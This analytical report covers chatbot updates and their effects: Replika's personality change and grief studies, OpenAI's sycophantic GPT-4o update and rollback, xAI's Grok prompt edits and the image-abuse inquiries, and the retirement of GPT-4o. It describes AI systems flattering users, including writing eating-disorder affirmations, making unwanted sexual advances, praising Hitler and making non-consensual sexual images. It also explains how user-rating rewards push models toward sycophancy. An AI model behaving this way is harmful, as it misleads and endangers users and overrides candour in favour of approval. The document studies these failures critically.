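De Freitas and his colleagues have since published a larger study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*, for the Harvard Gazette, that it analyses 54,861 posts and adds a second event, OpenAI's introduction of GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% among ChatGPT users. Of the posts expressing loss of an attachment, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% among ChatGPT users also mentioned mental health.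 OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a general assistant and had announced GPT-5 in advance, so the reaction isn't limited to companion apps or unannounced changes. The size of the Replika increase is less certain. The daily averages in the 2024 paper imply that about 25% of posts were already negative before the update, not 13%, so the result seems to depend on how researchers select and classify posts.

### The experiments

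De Freitas and colleagues ran two experiments with users of various AI companions to test whether a change of personality causes grief, which forum posts can't prove. Each participant read about an imaginary update to their own companion and rated how much they would mourn. The first experiment had 320 users, and the companion either stayed the same or turned cold and rejected attempts to spend time together. Half the participants also read that they could go back to the old version. The second had 302 users, and some of the updates were improvements.

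| Imagined update | Option to go back | Mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: no change | No | 8.5 |
| First experiment: no change | Yes | 16.2 |
| First experiment: companion turns cold | No | 50.6 |
| First experiment: companion turns cold | Yes | 39.0 |
| Second experiment: no change | Not mentioned | 13.9 |
| Second experiment: better understanding of language | Not mentioned | 21.4 |
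| Second experiment: can talk to thousands and love hundreds at once | Not mentioned | 40.0 |

The option to go back reduced mourning for a cold companion by about 12 points (d = 0.44), but people given that option still mourned a cold companion far more than an unchanged one (d = 0.92). When the companion had not changed, the option increased mourning slightly (d = 0.40), perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

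The researchers then estimated how much of the effect came from the belief that the companion was no longer itself. They attributed about 31 points of extra mourning to this belief, nearly all of the difference between a cold companion and an unchanged one. They also attributed 37 points of devaluation, or thinking less of the product, to it. But participants answered all these questions on the same page, so the analysis can't establish that the belief came before the grief. The researchers also departed from the statistical model they had registered in advance.

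The second experiment suggests that developers cannot assume users will welcome a more capable model. Participants agreed that both new versions were technically better, but they still mourned more when the only change was that the companion understood language better (d = 0.36), and much more when it could be in love with more than 600 other users at once (d = 1.01).

All these participants were imagining a loss, and people who expect to mourn may recover quickly or hardly notice the change. The Reddit posters had experienced a real loss, but they are unusually committed users. Posts per day quadrupled after the update, so some of the shift in tone may come from upset people posting more while contented users stayed silent. De Freitas told Boles that he doesn't know how much of the reaction reflects the kind of people who use these apps, for instance those with fewer offline friends. A word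 such as "depressed" in a post is not a diagnosis. The Replika data end before Luka restored the old version on 24 March, so they can't show how long the distress lasted or whether getting the old companion back relieved it.

### When a change protects users

Grief shows that a bond was strong, but not that it was good for the user. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021, in which users felt that their Replika had needs and emotions of its own that they had to look after.

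*Alignment Is Not Enough* compares this dependence to dysfunctional human relationships. A company that never altered such a companion would spare its users grief but also prolong their dependence.

Some users had also been asking for less sexual content, and the February filters made the app safer for them. Vice's Motherboard had reported in January 2023 that Replikas were making sexual advances to people who didn't want them, including on the free version. Some reviewers complained that this happened even after they had told the app they were under age. One man said that his Replika tried to act out a rape scene after he told it to stop.

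Luka could have protected children without taking role-play away from adults who wanted it, for example by checking ages and making sexual content opt-in. Age checks are easy to get around, though. In April 2025 the Garante found that a child could still register on Replika with a false date of birth, correct it afterwards and keep access. If a company can't tell which of its users are children, removing the feature for everyone protects more of them, but adults lose it too.

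Character.AI restricted only minors. On 29 October 2025, after families had sued it over harm to teenagers, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. In the meantime it limited them to two hours a day, with plans to reduce that further, and introduced new age checks. This gave teenagers almost four weeks to prepare, while Replika's users had no warning.

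The studies by De Freitas and colleagues don't cover Character.AI's restriction. A fair test of it would follow the same teenagers over several months and record their sleep, friendships and whether they moved to another chatbot. Counting forum posts would be a poor test, because teenagers who miss a character may complain online, while those who avoided harm have no reason to post about it. An option to go back reduced mourning in the experiments, but it is unsuitable here because it would restore the chats that the company had judged unsafe for teenagers.

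## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two years after Luka made Replika less accommodating, OpenAI made a far larger product more so. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version praised users and agreed with them even when they described something foolish or dangerous, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then explained how it had trained, tested and approved it, which providers rarely do after a bad change.

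### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality. Users soon posted screenshots of the model's answers.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects several examples. One user claimed to have steered a runaway trolley into three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and ChatGPT replied that this wasn't "wrong". When another complained about the flattery, ChatGPT said that noticing it showed more self-awareness than most people have. Other answers were more worrying. ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked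 for them. In a conversation that Fortune quoted, ChatGPT called it "incredibly powerful" that a user was claiming "identity as God".

Several of these users were joking or testing the model, so the screenshots show what it could write but not how often it did so or whether anyone came to harm. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

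OpenAI watched the early reaction for two days and decided on Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it made a quick edit to the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI rolled the update back to a version that was also sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. The DeepLearning.AI article gives a different replacement, a snapshot from November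 2024, but the Times account comes from people inside the company and fits OpenAI's statement that it restored the "previous" version.

The rollback therefore removed the most extreme flattery and left a milder form in place. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of the conversations had started before the April update, so the few days it was live can't account for all the cases.

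OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated badly. It had expected the update to be subtle, so it hadn't actively announced it, and it had put too little information in the release notes. Altman did post the model's name and the date, so this is a less clear case of a silent update than the Replika filters. But he didn't mention the change that users cared about, because OpenAI hadn't measured it.

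### How user ratings outweighed candour

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025) called that post relatively thin. He much preferred the longer account of 2 May, which reminded him of a good report on a service outage.

The longer account describes how OpenAI updates a model. The company starts with a base model and trains it on a wide range of good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

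For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main reward scores the candid answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.6. User ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share w of the total weight, then

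candid answer = 0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.7 − 0.2w

flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when w is 0.2. Once ratings carry more than 20% of the weight, the flattering answer wins.

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The main reward gives the candid answer a higher score throughout, and nobody has asked for flattery. But training keeps strengthening whichever answer has the higher combined score, so a modest change in how the rewards are weighted is enough to make it strengthen the flattering answer instead.

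In the same example, testing each change separately can miss the problem. If two changes each add 12 percentage points to the weight on user approval, starting from zero, the candid answer still scores higher with either change alone. With both, the weight is 24%, and the flattering answer scores 0.67 to the candid answer's 0.65. OpenAI described something similar. Its update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial individually. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

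OpenAI called this an early assessment. The company gave no weights or scores, and it didn't describe the most direct test, retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries also blamed training that had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy, even though it had written in its Model Spec that models should avoid it. Its offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions to test maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might cause.

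The risk was well known by then. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and its researchers warned that year that training on human feedback doesn't remove the tendency and may encourage it.

OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare what the groups do. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

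In the last check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt. Some said HH seemed slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and the good test results, and it launched HH "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. In that case, OpenAI's explanation leaves out something its staff had recognised.

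People liked HH in the tests but complained about it in public. The journalist Kelsey Piper guessed at the time that this was a "New Coke phenomenon", after the reformulated drink that beat the original in taste tests in the 1980s and then angered Coca-Cola's customers. Compliments that are pleasant at first can become tiresome with repetition. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical, so it isn't clear that most people disliked the new version.

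### Engagement as a motive

Many critics concluded that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering to keep people using it. Florida made this argument in a June 2026 lawsuit, which alleges that OpenAI built the chatbot to act as a friend or even a romantic partner to maximise engagement and subscription revenue (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*). Eight more states sued in October, citing the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users and makes them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The allegations in these lawsuits are untested.

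There is good evidence that engagement influenced the decision to launch. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for Nick Turley, who ran the product and oversaw the update. OpenAI says it looks at "usage patterns," among other things, in A/B tests. HH did well on this measure, and OpenAI released it over the objections of the team whose job was to judge its tone.

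The evidence that OpenAI wanted a flattering model is much weaker. The new training signal came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which record whether someone liked an answer, not whether they came back the next day. No one in the Times investigation describes training on return rates. OpenAI also withdrew HH after a few days, giving up whatever extra use it had brought, and GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less validating. The company may have acted mainly to limit the embarrassment, but if it had planned to flatter users, it would probably have made the flattery less conspicuous.

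OpenAI told the Times that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. That is sometimes true, but a return rate doesn't show whether people find a product useful or have come to depend on it. In a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused the problems, or people with problems may have used it more, but either way, heavier use was not a sign that people were doing well.

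After the rollback, OpenAI still had a commercial reason to make its chatbot more agreeable. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended in April, but more direct evidence may come from a multistate investigation that began in June 2026. According to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, the New York attorney general's office has demanded documents on how OpenAI keeps users engaged.

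### Do people prefer advice that flatters them?

The engagement argument depends on people liking sycophantic models and coming back to them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with advice about personal conflicts.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In every post they chose, the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the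 models endorsed the act 47% of the time. These rates count only answers that clearly took a side, which a typical model gave to about 885 of the 3,027 general advice questions.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed them or disagreed. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight rounds.

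After the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were in the right than those who talked to the other model, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. A friendly, human tone made no difference to these judgments, so making a chatbot sound more neutral would probably not solve the problem.

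People still preferred the sycophantic answers, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality, and they trusted the model more. They also rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions about 13% higher, or 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale in the live chats.

These results make OpenAI's explanation more believable. If people rate agreement more highly, training on their ratings will reward agreement, even if no one at the company intends it. Models from several companies had the same problem, so OpenAI's error in April can't be its only cause. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to remove a trait that users prefer.

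The experiments measured people's stated intentions after a single session, not whether they came back. They also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. People may therefore have been marking down a model that criticised them as much as rewarding one that flattered them, although both would favour the flattering model in user ratings. OpenAI's A/B tests did measure whether people came back, but the candidate versions also differed in areas such as science and coding, so flattery may not explain why people returned to HH.

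None of this shows what a company intended. An editor's summary published in *Science* with the paper by Cheng and colleagues describes sycophancy as "designed to increase user engagement", but the researchers studied models and users, not the companies' decisions.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as grounds to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and to add sycophancy to its pre-launch tests. It also promised to tell users about updates, "whether 'subtle' or not", and explain their known limitations. In some cases, it would let users opt in to an "alpha" test of a new version before launch. It also said that users would be able to choose from several default personalities.

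OpenAI has largely kept its promise to announce changes of tone. Its release notes include a dated entry for the January 2026 edit to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) covers another update to the same model on 10 February, which Altman announced as "Not a huge change". 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT's most-used model works again, details here* describes a series of adjustments that OpenAI announced for GPT-5.5 Instant after the model's release in May.

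OpenAI's record is worse on disclosing other changes and limitations. It broke its promise to announce even subtle changes when it waited weeks to disclose the January cut in reasoning effort. In its entry about the January prompt edit, it tells users that conversations will feel "smoother and more natural" but doesn't mention any drawback.

By autumn 2025, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly", and by January 2026 they could also adjust its warmth and use of emoji. It is unclear whether OpenAI has run an opt-in alpha test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) credits user feedback for that model's changes in tone, but the company could have collected this feedback from ordinary users after earlier launches.

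Some evidence suggests that OpenAI now tests for sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the company made GPT-5 warmer in 2025 after users complained that it was cold, and said that internal tests, which outsiders cannot verify, had found no increase in flattery.

OpenAI has also shown that it will hold back a model for some kinds of behaviour. In August 2026 it paused some work on models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) attributes the pause to potentially critical cybersecurity risks from the forthcoming Astra model and to signs that the model was acting against its intended goals. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described an alignment evaluation that such models must pass before even its own staff can use them. Both measures respond to dangers far more severe than flattery. Keeping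 the promise of May 2025 would be a harder commercial decision, because OpenAI would have to hold back a chatbot that users like when a few experienced testers think it is too eager to please.

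## Edits to Grok's instructions in 2025 and the owner's views

OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering by retraining it, and restoring the previous version took about a day. Editing a system prompt is much quicker. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly edited the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, and some of the edits changed what it wrote about politics or Musk. Grok also replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when users tag it to settle arguments, so an edit can reach people who have never opened a chatbot.

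A new prompt affects Grok's replies to every user as soon as xAI saves it, and xAI can undo the edit just as quickly. But a sentence asking for bluntness makes blunt wording more likely on every subject, including ones its author never thought about, because a model doesn't carry out instructions one by one as a conventional program would.

### From February to November 2025

In February, a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok 3's instructions for handling search results. According to VentureBeat, they included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the instruction was real. According to Fortune (2025), he told users that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".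 He also wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point", in a post quoted by the Latin Times. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out, but it is unclear how long it had been there.

The next, more conspicuous episode began in the early hours of 14 May, when Grok started telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa even when they had asked about something else, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. This went on for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. It didn't name the person responsible or disclose the wording. Grok gave users a version of the instruction, which it could have invented.

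Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible. xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers more closely.

The July edits followed a complaint from Musk. In June, Grok had written that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, xAI had instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and Fortune reported that xAI had also instructed it to assume that some information from the media was biased. Within days, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic remarks.

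xAI apologised on 12 July and gave a technical explanation. It said that an update to the software around the @grok account had activated outdated instructions for 16 hours, and that the underlying model was not at fault. One of these lines described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it could echo an extremist who tagged it. On this account, nobody at xAI had asked for antisemitism, but the company had put instructions to be provocative and to imitate users into the same prompt.

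Users also noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, so his views entered the answers without any known instruction to use them. xAI said that the model had no opinions of its own and was inferring what its maker would want. The company added an instruction that answers should come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI", according to The Decoder.

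In November, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. On 20 November, users shared answers that rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and placed him among the greatest minds in history. Musk wrote that people had manipulated Grok through "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to provoke absurd answers. That may explain some answers, but others came from simple comparison questions that didn't ask for flattery. xAI deleted many of the replies. Users did not find an instruction like the one in February, so training or search results may have caused the praise.

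### What the New York Times measured

The New York Times tested the effect of the edits in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. They attached the system prompts that xAI had used at different times to recreate Grok's older behaviour. The analysis covered thousands of answers, according to WBUR (2025).

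One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. On 11 July xAI told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and the shift to the right accelerated. Grok had said on 8 July that the number of genders was potentially infinite, but after the 11 July edit it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

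By 11 July, the edits had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. FlowingData (2025), a statistics blog, quotes the Times as also finding that about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left. On 15 July, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Later changes brought Grok closer to neutral, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

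These figures are weaker evidence of a general shift to the right than they first appear. Of the 41 answers, about 14 (a third) moved left, and between 21 (just over half) and 27 (all the rest) moved right. If each answer that moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about 31% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 27 to 14 about 6% of the time. The counts also don't show how far each answer moved. The edits clearly changed answers, but their effects differed by subject.

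The experiment is good evidence that the instructions caused the differences, because the reporters changed the instructions while asking the same system the same questions. The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions supports this conclusion, because its answers to the 41 questions were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

The replay is less informative about what people on X saw, because the @grok account also reads the conversation around a post, and the outdated instructions that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts were not in the prompts it published. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, between two of the edits, so some of the changes users noticed that week may have come from the new model. The replay also cannot show who ordered an edit or why.

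### Mistakes, corrections or promotion

xAI's claim that employees acted without permission is plausible for February and May. Both edits contradicted its public commitment to neutrality, both embarrassed it, and it reversed them quickly. But outsiders have only xAI's word for it. Neowin reported that the May edit bypassed the company's review process, which was less than three months after Babuschkin had described an employee doing much the same. Even if both accounts are true, xAI had let one person change the answers that everyone received.

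xAI adopted the July instructions openly, after Musk had promised changes, so they need a different explanation. The company says it wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", and Musk believed it had learned a left-wing bias. A study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business gives his concern some support. More than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of answers from eight companies' models, including xAI's. On 18 of 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. The Times found that Grok without its prompt resembled ChatGPT and Gemini, so many Americans might not have considered that version neutral.

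But an answer can seem slanted without being wrong, and the way xAI made its corrections weakens its case that it was removing bias. A company trying to remove bias would test many questions from both sides and check the new answers against evidence. xAI sometimes reacted to single answers that Musk disliked. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns, as WBUR reported. Both answers are contestable opinions, so replacing one with the other didn't make Grok more neutral.

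This is strong evidence that Musk's views influenced the edits. There is less evidence that xAI set out to protect or promote him personally. The February line shielded him from criticism, and the November answers flattered him. But xAI withdrew the February line, and in July it told Grok not to rely on his stated beliefs. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Grok often contradicted Musk. A third of the answers in the Times test also moved away from the direction he wanted. He may have tried to control Grok's politics and partly failed, since a short instruction is an unreliable way to change many different answers.

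### What publishing the prompts made checkable

Before xAI began publishing Grok's prompt, users could sometimes get the chatbot to print it. Babuschkin said in February that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that people could see what it was asking Grok to do. After the May episode, xAI put the instructions for its chat assistant and its @grok account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. IT-Online quotes xAI's promise that the public could review every prompt change and give feedback. Anyone could then compare dated versions, and researchers could run them on the same questions, as the Times did.

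xAI blamed the July posts on a line about offending people who are politically correct, but Willison couldn't find that line in the published history of Grok's prompts. xAI was updating the history by hand. Willison recommended that the company publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use, which would prevent such omissions if the software covered every instruction.

Even then, readers would have to trust that Grok was using the published text. They also couldn't see changes to the model's weights, the search results it receives, or the software that assembles its instructions. Publication would have exposed the February line, but it could not have shown why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions. Readers also can't tell what effects a prompt will have just by reading it. Someone who read an instruction to be politically incorrect might have expected ruder answers but probably wouldn't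 have predicted praise for Hitler. To find out, xAI or an outsider would have to test the new prompt on a wide range of questions before it went live.

### How governments responded in 2025

Governments reacted within days to the July posts. On 9 July, a court in Ankara blocked access in Turkey to some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report xAI to the European Commission over offensive remarks about Polish politicians, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk. The Commission said it was in contact with X.

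The Turkish and Polish responses were about insults to politicians, and neither addressed the less visible edits that the Times measured. Turkey's order also shows a risk of government control, because a rule against insulting a president can suppress accurate criticism as well as abuse. The Commission had been investigating X since 2023, but it opened a formal case about Grok only after a dispute over images.

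### The image-editing dispute of January 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress them or put them in a sexual pose. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days, according to LexisNexis (2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. In January, Musk denied knowing of any nude pictures of minors made by Grok.

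X first put the responsibility on users. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The company then limited image generation to paying customers, according to *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026). X argued that this would make abusers easier to hold accountable. The restriction also reduced the number of people who could make the images, but it left a harmful feature available to anyone who paid and gave people who wanted it a reason to subscribe. The British government objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

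By 15 January, X said it had also introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, welcomed this but continued the investigation it had opened three days earlier. Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly.

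SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and by then the owner of xAI, had to describe these risks to investors in a filing before selling shares to the public. Clubic reports that SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. SpaceX also warned that inquiries could make it lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok in January.

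### Where the inquiries stand in late 2026

Ofcom's case concerns X, where people shared the images. In February 2026, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom then planned to test Grok on X, using its own accounts and devices. In the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It set aside the duties to protect children from legal pornography after X had fixed faults in its age checks, without deciding whether X had broken those duties.

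Ofcom has not issued a provisional decision, and it plans another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Britain's Information Commissioner has also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, and Ireland's data protection authority began one in February into how X and Grok use Europeans' personal data.

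The European Commission opened its case on 26 January. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. The case was still undecided on 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, and that one classifies the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X or connected to it closely enough that the reports should have covered it. If the Commission agrees, platforms could no longer leave a built-in chatbot out of their risk assessments.

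A decision against X might not take effect quickly. In late 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in a separate case, partly over its blue checkmarks. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department has applied to support X's case.

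## The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

xAI's edits altered Grok's answers on some subjects. In August 2025 OpenAI removed a whole model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT and put GPT-5 in its place. GPT-4o had been the default since May 2024, for 451 days by the count in Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), and it was the model whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn in April. Some people had built their work around it, and others thought of it as a friend. They campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, won it back for paying users within days, and lost it again six months later.

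### Five days in August

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5 to all logged-in ChatGPT users on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes it as more accurate than GPT-4o and "less effusively agreeable". Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that eight older models disappeared from each account as soon as GPT-5 arrived. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Only developers using the API could keep using the older models.

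Complaints soon filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people whose work routines had broken and others who felt bereaved. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for subscribers to Plus, the standard paid plan. He later wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for work "was a mistake".

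OpenAI returned GPT-4o to the menu for all paying users on 12 August, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Altman added that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model again. People on the free plan did not get it back.

### How the router chose a model

GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a set of models. A fast model answered most questions, a slower reasoning model worked through harder ones before replying, and a router chose between them. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred, and whether answers were correct. When users reached their usage limit, a smaller "mini" version took over.

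A router can improve answers because most people never switched models themselves. Within three days of GPT-5's launch, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users rose from 7% to 24%, according to figures from Altman that Willison (2025) quoted.

Whether a router saves money depends on what users would have done without it. At launch OpenAI charged developers $10 per million tokens of GPT-5 output, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. Suppose that a quick answer takes 300 tokens and a reasoned one takes 3,000, including the working-out. At that price the quick answer costs 0.3 cents and the reasoned one 3 cents. If the router sends one request in ten to the reasoning model, the average cost is

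0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.57 cents

That is 81% less than reasoning about every request would cost, but 90% more than answering every request quickly would. In this example, the router saves money on a subscriber who would always have picked the reasoning model, but adds costs for a free user who would never have picked it.

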